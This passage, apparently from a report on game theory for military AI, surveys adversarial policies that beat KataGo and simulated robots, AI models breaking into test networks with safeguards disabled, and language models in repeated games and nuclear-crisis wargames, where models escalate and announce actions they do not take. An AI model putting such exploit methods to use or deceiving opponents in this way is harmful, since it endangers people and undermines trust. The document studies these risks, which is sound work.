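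The simulator can also be wrong about the world. The bound on payoff errors applies whatever their cause, as Lanier and colleagues point out, but running the simulator more often can't show how far it is from reality. For example, it may misjudge the effort an attack takes, which can change within months. In the earlier example of two sites worth 3 and 1, suppose site A is a well-secured network, and breaking in takes effort that the attacker values at 2, whether or not the attack succeeds. If the guard is at A with probability 0.26, a strike on A earns the attacker 3 × 0.74 − 2 = 0.22, and a strike on B earns 0.26. The attacker chooses B, and the defender loses 0.26 a night.

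If a new tool makes the effort negligible, the attacker switches to A and the defender loses 2.22 a night. The attacker already switches once the effort drops below 1.96. An optimal schedule usually leaves the attacker nearly indifferent between targets, so it is most sensitive to small changes in the attacker's effort where the defender has economised most.

The real cost of attacking a network has been falling quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models could break into a much better protected network without human help. They succeeded in every completed run, although the designers had not deliberately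 left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the quickest run at about $50. A defence schedule from early 2026 that treated such a network as too expensive to attack would now use the wrong payoffs.

The test does not supply the right payoffs. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and according to Thesis9, a setup error gave the attacker a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation of one of the two models on different targets, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The most important limitation is that no security team was defending the network. In PSRO's terms, the institute measured the attacker's results against a single defender policy, which is to do nothing once the attack has begun. To estimate how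 much an active defence would raise the attacker's costs, an analyst would also need the attacker's results against other defender policies, which are the missing entries in the payoff matrix.

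## Experiments: opponents trained to beat strong agents

An analyst who suspects that a trained agent has a hidden weakness can train a second agent whose only task is to find it. The analyst first freezes the trained agent, the victim, so that it stops learning. The attacker then plays against it over and over and learns from the results. Suppose T(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that state s leads to state s′ when the attacker does a and the victim does b, and π(b | s) is the probability that the victim does b in state s. With π fixed, the attacker faces a single-player problem with the probabilities

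T_π(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b).

For once a player can safely treat its opponent like the weather, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for a best response.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the victim's exploitability is at least the attacker's average payoff minus the value of the game. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players swap sides after every game, the value is 1/2. If an attacker wins 90 per cent of its games, the victim's exploitability is therefore at least 0.4, and a better attacker might raise this lower bound. In small games a program can calculate the best response exactly, and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does so by linear programming. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many for an exact calculation, so researchers have to use the lower bound from a trained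 attacker.

### Winning by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers to beat simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47 per cent of the time. The attacker that replaced it won 86 per cent of the time without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker had trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent as many as its victims.

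To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner, replacing it in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then beat the attacker 99 per cent of the time, but did worse than before against the normal blocker, which now won 78 per cent of the time. So the attacker had been winning through what the runner observed, not by physically obstructing it. A rational runner would have ignored that information if it did more harm than good.

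Strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the victims in the blocking game, where blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of the time. In a penalty shootout, random and limp goalkeepers won 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so the attacker's success there is less remarkable. Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks. The attacker produced patterns very unlike those of normal play, but random opponents produced patterns almost as unusual, so unusual activity alone doesn't explain the defeats.

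The attack was weaker when the attacker had less freedom. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the match, the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. In 88 per cent of matches, one victim fell over trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker did worse than normal opponents. The attack also did badly with four-legged robots, which have fewer joints for the victim to observe. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, found that they couldn't exploit agents in a simple pushing game until they added a channel over which the players could send each other symbols. The symbols had no effect on the game, and an ideal player would have ignored them. With 50 symbols to choose from, an attacker learned to confuse its victim with them. An attacker could confuse a drone in the same way if the drone takes in more radio traffic than it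 needs.

### The attack on KataGo

These robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, was a much harder target. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a tree search uses this output to look ahead. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

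Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained their attackers much as KataGo's developers had trained KataGo, except that the attackers could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Their first attacker exploited KataGo's scoring rules, under which hopeless stones still count if nobody has captured them. It got KataGo to pass too early, passed in turn and won on the count. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. With a rule against early passing in place, it lost all of the next 1,000 games.

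Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the patched program. This one lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller group, surrounds the ring and captures it. The attack also works without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

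At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and at 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer. The attacker used only 600 visits, and its training took 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

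A person can learn the attacker's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert amateur, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving KataGo a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, has suggested that the network learned a way of counting a group's empty neighbouring points that works when the stones branch like a tree and fails when they form a loop. He points out in the discussion *Go has been un-solved* that KataGo solves similar problems when no large loop is present. Wang and colleagues found supporting evidence inside the network. When they changed a single stone to break the loop, the activity changed little in one layer but a lot in a few channels of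 the next.

### Stronger than KataGo, weaker than an amateur

The attacker that beats KataGo loses to most amateurs. Rating systems can't represent this, because they give each player a single number. In the Elo system, familiar from chess, a player who wins 97.3 per cent of games against an opponent should be rated

400 × log₁₀(0.973/0.027) ≈ 620

points above it. The attacker would then rank far above KataGo, and KataGo ranks above every human. But the amateurs beat the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors.

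The results on KataGo are evidence against the view that such cycles fade as players improve. Some researchers had expected them to fade because strong players of real games have fewer gross weaknesses. But a rating measures performance only against the opponents a player usually meets, so a highly rated player can still have an exploitability close to the maximum.

Results against KataGo suggest that exploiting a specific weakness can help a player far more than general skill. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional, beat KataGo by two games to one. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that Shin received two extra stones and more thinking time because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. By exploiting a specific weakness, Pelrine had beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it nine stones, though the playing conditions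 also differed.

### Training the weakness away

An obvious defence is to train the victim further against the attacker. When Gleave and colleagues did this with their runner, the attacker's win rate fell from 87 per cent to about 10. A runner that trained only against the attacker lost its ability to deal with the normal blocker. Training against both opponents mostly prevented this, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 per cent. But a new attacker trained against either of the retrained runners won at least as often as the first had, though it now had to make contact, tripping the runner by lying in its path.

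Wu began defending KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the ring trap was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won only about 6 per cent of games, even when KataGo did not search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

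*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports a new ring attack that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The project's results page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that it won 27 per cent at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack that uses no ring. KataGo gives away two stones and expects to take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This attack was trained with 6 per cent as much computing as KataGo and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but KataGo avoids it much better with more search. Wu added both attacks to the practice positions, and Tseng and colleagues then beat the next version with a larger ring.

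They also built two defences of their own. For the first, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which it trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. After each round, KataGo usually beat the attackers it had already met, but new ones still got through. For the second, they replaced the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its judgement of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore miss a large loop. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players, but a ring attack beat it too. With 65,536 visits per move, the defended programs fared as follows:

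| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The nine-round program also shows that a failed attack can wrongly suggest a program is safe at high search. One attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing as the program, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, and further training brought no improvement. Yet a different attacker won 42 per cent of games against the same program at 65,536 visits.

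Czempin and Gleave instead trained the victim against a population of opponents from the start. In a game of laser tag, an attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to get ahead of a victim that had trained by self-play for 25 million. Larger populations, of up to 80 opponents, made the attack take longer, but attackers that trained for up to twice as long as the victim still came out ahead on average. The largest population also required about 80 times as much training. In the pushing game, two opponents gave as much protection as sixteen, probably because the game allows only a few distinct strategies.

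### Where things stood in 2026

KataGo moved to transformer networks in 2026. In its announcement *Transformers are here*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These improvements apply to ordinary play and don't show how the new networks would do against an attacker trained specifically to beat them. The defeat of Tseng and colleagues' transformer is a reason to doubt that they would hold up, although that network was much smaller and less thoroughly trained than it could have been. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu still counts circular groups among the things that are difficult for Go programs.

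*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests on agents that play the fighting game Street Fighter. Opponents trained to exploit these agents scored between 0.90 and 0.96 on a measure where lower scores mean the agent is more robust. Agents that had trained in a league of varied opponents were no more robust than the others. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks.

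The results for the bluffing game Liar's Poker are more encouraging. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent trained to approach an equilibrium instead of just to beat its latest opponent. In a small three-player version of the game, trained exploiters won about 1.0 units on average against an early version of Solly and only about 0.25 against later ones. These figures are also lower bounds on how much an exploiter could win, but they suggest that the choice of training method matters. Tseng and colleagues also list such methods, along with PSRO, as possible ways to make a Go program robust.

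An enemy may also be able to remove some of an agent's options, for example by jamming a link or blocking a road. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested this on agents trained by self-play in poker and other games. An adversary that learned which actions to remove did far more damage than random removal. In one family of poker games, its advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The victims didn't recover with further training. The results are weak evidence about how exploitable these agents are under the normal rules, which don't let players remove each other's actions, but military opponents often have such powers.

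### Could an enemy do this?

Idealised self-play would have ended at an equilibrium that no opponent could exploit, so the attacks prove that these agents had not reached one. Their strong play had not revealed this. Go players had studied with KataGo for years before the attack, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness.

Self-play's failure to find the best response is a more likely explanation for KataGo's weakness than the cycling that spoils learning in matching pennies. KataGo practised against a copy of itself that misjudged rings in the same way, so neither side had learned to set the trap and punish the mistake. Cycling is less likely because Go hides nothing from either player, so it has an equilibrium in which neither randomises. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because they found the weakness in two quite different kinds of network.

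The main attack on KataGo used the equivalent of about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, against a copy that the attacker could query at will. A military enemy might not get so much practice, and secrecy does help. When Wang and colleagues turned the same attacker on two Go programs it had not trained against, it won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games. But people who understood its strategy adapted it and beat several other programs, including the closed-source FineArt. An enemy could also capture a drone or steal its software. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so a stolen copy would remain accurate until the next update.

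Attackers may also come to need less practice. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains against deliberately flawed opponents and old versions of itself. During a session, it uses earlier hands to work out what its current opponent is doing wrong. Czempin and Gleave suggest that developers limit how often outsiders can query an agent, but they doubt that their own defence would stop a nation-state.

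Search and retraining make attacks harder, but both have limits in the field. Search takes time, and a drone under fire can't spend an hour on each decision. Retraining works well against attacks the defender has already seen, but someone has to find them first. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. They suggest that a victim that keeps learning while the attacker probes it might do better, but this would mean no longer freezing models after testing.

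The experimental design also has to change for general-sum games, because an attacker rewarded only for its victim's losses may wreck the task for both sides. In a cooperative cooking game, for example, it could block the kitchen so that even a perfect partner would score nothing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) addresses this by requiring the attacker to remain rational. The resulting attacks exposed real weaknesses in fixed agents without sabotaging the task. This kind of attacker is more useful for testing whether a drone can work safely with an ally or avoid a war with a rival.

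## Experiments: language models in games with known solutions

Nobody can calculate the best way to play Go, so researchers could show that KataGo played imperfectly only by beating it. In a game with two players and two actions, an experimenter can work out the equilibria on paper and measure how far a player departs from them. The experimenter can also change one feature at a time, and theory predicts which changes should matter. For example, telling the players which round is the last should reduce cooperation, while multiplying every payoff by ten should make no difference. The drawback for testing language-model agents is that the models trained on textbooks full of the best-known small games and their solutions.

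### Repeated games and model families

An early study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in finitely repeated games against each other and against simple human-like strategies. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but poorly in games that require coordination.

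Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mostly against ten hand-written programs such as tit for tat and grim trigger. The models made almost 32,000 decisions, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the drone game. They knew the probability that the match would end after each round. Cooperation needs at least an even chance of another round, so in theory players can sustain it when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 per cent, but not when it is 75 per cent.

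| Chance of ending after each round | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well gained places in the next phase. In the shortest matches, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 places to 16, while OpenAI's model had lost all its places by the third phase. Their average scores per move were close, at 2.21 and 2.17, but the selection rule magnified small differences by squaring each strategy's score relative to the average.

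Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that each company's models have a lasting "strategic fingerprint", with Gemini ruthless, OpenAI's models trusting, and Anthropic's Claude forgiving. However, they used small models and ran each of the main tournaments only once. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. GPT-4o mini again cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50.3 per cent of the time compared with 28.5 per cent, but the order was reversed in newer models, with GPT-5 Nano cooperating 1.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 per cent. Affonso found that a model's developer is a better predictor of cooperation than its size or reasoning ability, but these results show that predictions based on the developer can go out of date within a few generations.

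A model's behaviour early in a contest can also be a poor predictor of its behaviour at the end. In ten-round games with a known last round, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round.

### Attack or do nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a simpler contest that resembles the security dilemma. In each period, two agents running on the same model choose whether to attack or do nothing. The prompt ranks the outcomes for each agent from best to worst: attacking alone, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. The game ends at the first attack, or after ten periods without one.

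In the baseline version, the agents don't know how many periods there will be. Chupilkin then changed one thing at a time, by adding a third agent, announcing that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting the agents post public messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The percentages that ended in war were as follows:

| | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
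|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

Chupilkin concludes that the models reproduce well-known mechanisms from international relations: extra rivals make peace less stable, a known endpoint undermines cooperation, and communication supports restraint. No model moved in the opposite direction in any version. But two of the three effects have simpler explanations.

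Adding a third agent makes war more likely even if each agent behaves as before, because a single attack is enough to start one. If each GPT-5 Mini agent attacks independently with probability 1/2, war occurs in 75 per cent of games with two agents and 87.5 per cent with three. The same calculation for all four models gives an average of 71 per cent with three agents, so the extra agent alone would explain about a third of the increase from 65 to 81.3 per cent. Most of the rest comes from Claude Sonnet, which went from no wars to six in 20 games.

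Telling the agents that they could send messages reduced the number of wars from 52 in the baseline to 34, but the content of the messages made no measurable difference to whether peace lasted. An agent could read its rival's message only in the following period. In each version, all but one of the wars began in the first period, when no agent could yet have read a message. The agents may have held back because they expected talking to keep the peace later, or the mention of messages may have made the prompt sound friendlier.

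### What the ranking leaves open

Game theory makes a definite prediction only if the prompt defines the game. Chupilkin ranked the payoffs instead of giving numbers so that the results would not depend on an arbitrary scale. But the prompt also doesn't specify whether payoffs add up from one period to the next, and the game is different if they do.

If only the final outcome counts, an agent never does worse by attacking at once than by waiting. If payoffs add up over periods, lasting peace may be worth more than a successful attack. Suppose an agent earns 5 for attacking alone, which ends the game, 3 for each period of mutual peace, 1 if both attack and 0 if only the other attacks. If another period follows with probability δ, lasting peace earns 3/(1 − δ), so peace is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.4. Immediate war is also an equilibrium, because an agent that expects an attack earns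 1 by attacking and 0 otherwise. Claude Sonnet's war rate of zero and GPT-5's of 95 per cent are therefore each close to an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.4, but nobody told the agents what δ was.

The models seem to have interpreted the prompt differently, which may explain some of the apparent difference in their aggression. Claude Sonnet described attacking as sacrificing "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes for a single best outcome", which assumes that payoffs add up across periods. A GPT-5 agent wrote that attacking strictly dominated doing nothing, which is true of a single period but not necessarily of the whole game.

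In the version with a known end, game theory predicts that both agents will attack in the tenth period if they haven't already, and all 80 games did end in war. But the ranking of the payoffs doesn't determine when war should start. If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and add up across periods, an agent that waits in the ninth period can expect a total of 4, with 3 from that period and 1 from mutual attack in the tenth. Attacking alone earns 5, so the agent attacks in the ninth period, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. If attacking alone earned 3.5, the ranking would be the same, but peace until the tenth period would also be an equilibrium.

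In 60 of the 80 games, war began in the first period. The reasoning in Gemini's logs runs backwards from period ten to period one and ends with the claim that attacking immediately is the only rational strategy. That follows if only the final outcome counts, but if payoffs add up across periods, it depends on numbers that weren't in the prompt. The models may have matched the game to a standard problem and given the standard answer. We can't tell from their logs whether this happened, partly because the prompt puts the action first and the reasoning last, so a model that fills in the fields in that order explains its choice after making it.

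### The same game in different words

Researchers can test whether models work from the payoffs by presenting the same game in a different form. Chupilkin objects that a game can be worded in endless ways, and that even a small change may alter the game in theory. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, largely avoided this objection by multiplying every payoff by the same number, which leaves all best responses and equilibria unchanged.

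Five commercial models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs were penalties. The experiment used ten penalty scales, from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original. Grok 4.20 cooperated 27.4 per cent of the time at one scale and 91.0 per cent at another. The other models' rates varied by 8 to 24 percentage points, often in opposite directions, so averaging across models hid much of the effect of scale.

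Han and colleagues also told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when called selfish than when called cooperative. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the instruction, but Qwen3 and Grok still did the opposite. The models' sensitivity to scale depended on the prompt's language, but the language comparisons are less reliable because the Arabic and Chinese prompts stated penalties while telling the agents to maximise a reward.

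The story around a game also affects how models play. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that models cooperate about 31 percentage points more when a prompt describes friends sharing something than when it describes a business deal with the same payoffs. This estimate is rough because it comes from reconstructing the results of earlier studies. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that models chose the equilibrium action about 91 per cent of the time in 490 prisoner's dilemmas that had payoffs but no story. Adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories also moved models towards self-interested play. A model's behaviour with a bare payoff table may therefore be a poor guide to how it will respond to a military briefing.

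Even the names of the actions can change how often a model cooperates. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, told models to maximise their own payoffs over 50 rounds. Llama 3 70B and two versions of Qwen2.5 cooperated in every round when the prompt called the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". When it called them "Circle" and "Square", their cooperation rates fell to between 36 and 52 per cent. These are older models, and in this test they answered without reasoning first. When Llama reasoned step by step with the original names, it almost always defected.

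*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should routinely test rewordings of this kind. Chupilkin's checks compare models but keep each version's wording fixed, so they can't show how much the war rates depend on the wording.

### Reasoning or recall

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested four models on 48 randomly generated games, which had no published answers for the models to recall. Each game had two players and two actions with neutral names. The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, played close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of the games, and Llama 3 70B in none. In the twelve games whose only equilibrium was mixed, no model played close to it.

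Other tests on older or smaller models also suggest recall. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), models without built-in reasoning cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time in the harmony game, where cooperating is best for a player whatever the other does. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a mid-sized model cooperated more when a game had no fixed end, as theory suggests, but showed no sign of working backwards from a known last round. It appeared to choose a strategy that suited the type of game without calculating what each round required.

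*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a reasoning model sentence by sentence as it reasons about an opponent that always cooperates. In the paper's example, the model's probability of defecting rose sharply only after it became confident about what kind of opponent it faced. This order is consistent with the model using its belief about the opponent to decide.

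But a model can calculate an equilibrium correctly and still not play it. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. In the most unequal version, the prizes are in these proportions, with the row player's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
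| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time regardless of the size of the prize for Top, just as a guard's odds depend only on the attacker's payoffs. All six models chose Top between 95 and 99.7 per cent of the time when they reasoned before choosing. In Goeree and Holt's experiments, 96 per cent of people chose Top.

Foster read a sample of the replies. In all 48 from two of the open models and from Claude Haiku as the column player, the model worked out the correct mix and then argued for one action. This is defensible in a single game, because both actions earn the same against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. But copies of the model tend to pick the same action, and an opponent can exploit this. An opponent who knows the row player will choose Top can choose Right and earn 2 instead of 1.5, and the row player then earns 1 instead of 1.875.

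In a separate task, Foster told the models which probabilities to use. The models that reasoned before choosing nearly always picked the likelier action, so a model told to guard site A with probability 3/4 would probably guard it every night. When the models were shown their previous choices, they produced patterns instead of random sequences. When told to choose between two actions with equal probability, Gemma 4 chose each action exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences, so an opponent who kept count could always predict the tenth choice.

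Average frequencies can hide this kind of failure. When the prizes were symmetric, most of the models playing as the row player chose whichever action the prompt listed first, and the average was one half only because Foster varied the order. Affonso's finding that models approximate the equilibrium in matching pennies therefore doesn't show that they are hard to predict.

A random-number tool largely solved the problem when Foster stated the probabilities. In the game itself, the models could choose whether to use the tool, and Gemma 4 used it in only 7 per cent of decisions with unequal prizes. Against four of the six models, an opponent could still earn between 4 and 14 per cent more than its equilibrium payoff. When a guard's correct odds are known, it would be safer for an ordinary program to make the draw and give the model the result.

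### Equilibria for language-model players

If a model doesn't optimise the payoffs in its prompt, an equilibrium between payoff-maximisers may be the wrong prediction. Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, proposes treating the prompt as the strategy. Each player is an operator who picks a prompt, and the model turns that prompt into probabilities over actions. If U_A(x, y) is operator A's expected payoff from prompts x and y, an equilibrium requires

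U_A(x*, y*) ≥ U_A(x, y*) for every prompt x available to A,

and the same for the other operator. If each has finitely many prompts and can choose among them at random, Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

This can give different predictions from ordinary equilibrium. Suppose the defender of the sites worth 3 and 1 has two prompts, one that makes the model guard A every night and one that makes it guard A nine nights in ten. The operator does best with the second prompt, which loses an average of 0.9 a night to an attacker who strikes B. The operator has no reason to change prompts, although the ordinary equilibrium would lose only 0.75. If a third prompt made the model guard B every night, the operator could use it on one random night in four and the "always A" prompt on the others. This would produce the equilibrium odds even though the model itself never randomises under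 either prompt. A different model could therefore change the equilibrium even if the payoffs stayed the same.

Zhu's example, a game of rock-paper-scissors, contains an arithmetic error. It gives one pair of prompts an expected payoff of about 0.075, but under the stated probabilities every pair has an expected payoff of exactly zero, so every pair is an equilibrium. A more serious problem is that an operator has to measure what each prompt makes the model do, and Han and colleagues' results suggest that these measurements may no longer hold if only the units change. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) applies the same definition to attackers and defenders of computer networks, where conditions change constantly.

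Some models may still end up playing an ordinary equilibrium after enough rounds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents approach Nash equilibrium play in infinitely repeated games if they update their beliefs about opponents properly and learn to respond well to those beliefs. Experiments are needed to test whether a given model meets these conditions, and the proof is of little use for predicting play in a crisis that lasts only a few rounds.

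Opposing sides may also be running the same model. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash played two-player games against copies of themselves, they mostly got higher payoffs than they would have in the lowest-payoff Nash equilibrium. This may be because a model expects its copy to make the same choice.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn this idea into a solution concept for symmetric games. Let b be the probability, as a player judges it, that the other player will copy any change it makes. If both use strategy s, they are at a similarity equilibrium when, for every alternative s′,

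u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s),

where u is the player's payoff and the second term is what the other player does. At b = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, which is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Switching from cooperation to defection saves 1, but with probability b it also loses 2. Cooperation is therefore stable if b is at least 1/2, and above 1/2 it is the only similarity equilibrium. Ordinary theory predicts defection at every value of b.

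Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to their opponent, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent and stopped cooperating at higher levels, which their concept doesn't explain. Kundu and colleagues designed the concept to capture behaviour they had already observed, so the results from the six models that fit it are not an independent test.

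The models also relied too readily on similarity scores from irrelevant sources. When the prompt said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku still cooperated. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. A rival could exploit these agents by sending them a made-up similarity score and then defecting.

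## Experiments: language models in simulated military crises

Chupilkin's agents could only attack or do nothing. Leaders in a real crisis have many more options, so other researchers have put language models in charge of fictional countries in wargames. A wargame is a simulated conflict in which the participants' decisions affect what happens next. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, study open-ended wargames, in which players describe their moves and an umpire describes the results, both in ordinary language.

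Realistic crisis briefings do not assign a payoff to every outcome. Researchers might write that allies are watching or that the regime may fall, but they leave the model to judge how much worse a nuclear war would be. Without those payoffs, nobody can calculate an equilibrium or measure how far a model departs from it. Researchers instead compare models with each other, with human experts, or with themselves under a different briefing. These comparisons can show that a change of briefing changes a model's behaviour, but not that either behaviour is a mistake.

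*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early simulation. Eight copies of one model each governed a nation for 14 days, choosing daily from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Another language model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4, the only one of the five not trained on human ratings of its answers. In the same year, Max Lamparth and co-workers compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their choices.

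### Thirty options, from surrender to nuclear war

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a more elaborate crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

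Each turn, both leaders chose at the same time from 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The other 21 rose through sanctions, conventional war, nuclear threats and limited nuclear strikes to an all-out attack on the enemy's cities. The models read descriptions of the options but did not see the numbers, from −95 to 1,000, that Payne used to rank them.

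Each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The announcement was cheap talk, and because the opponent saw it only on the following turn, a model could use it only to build a reputation. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, in which the program replaced it with an option one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

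| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
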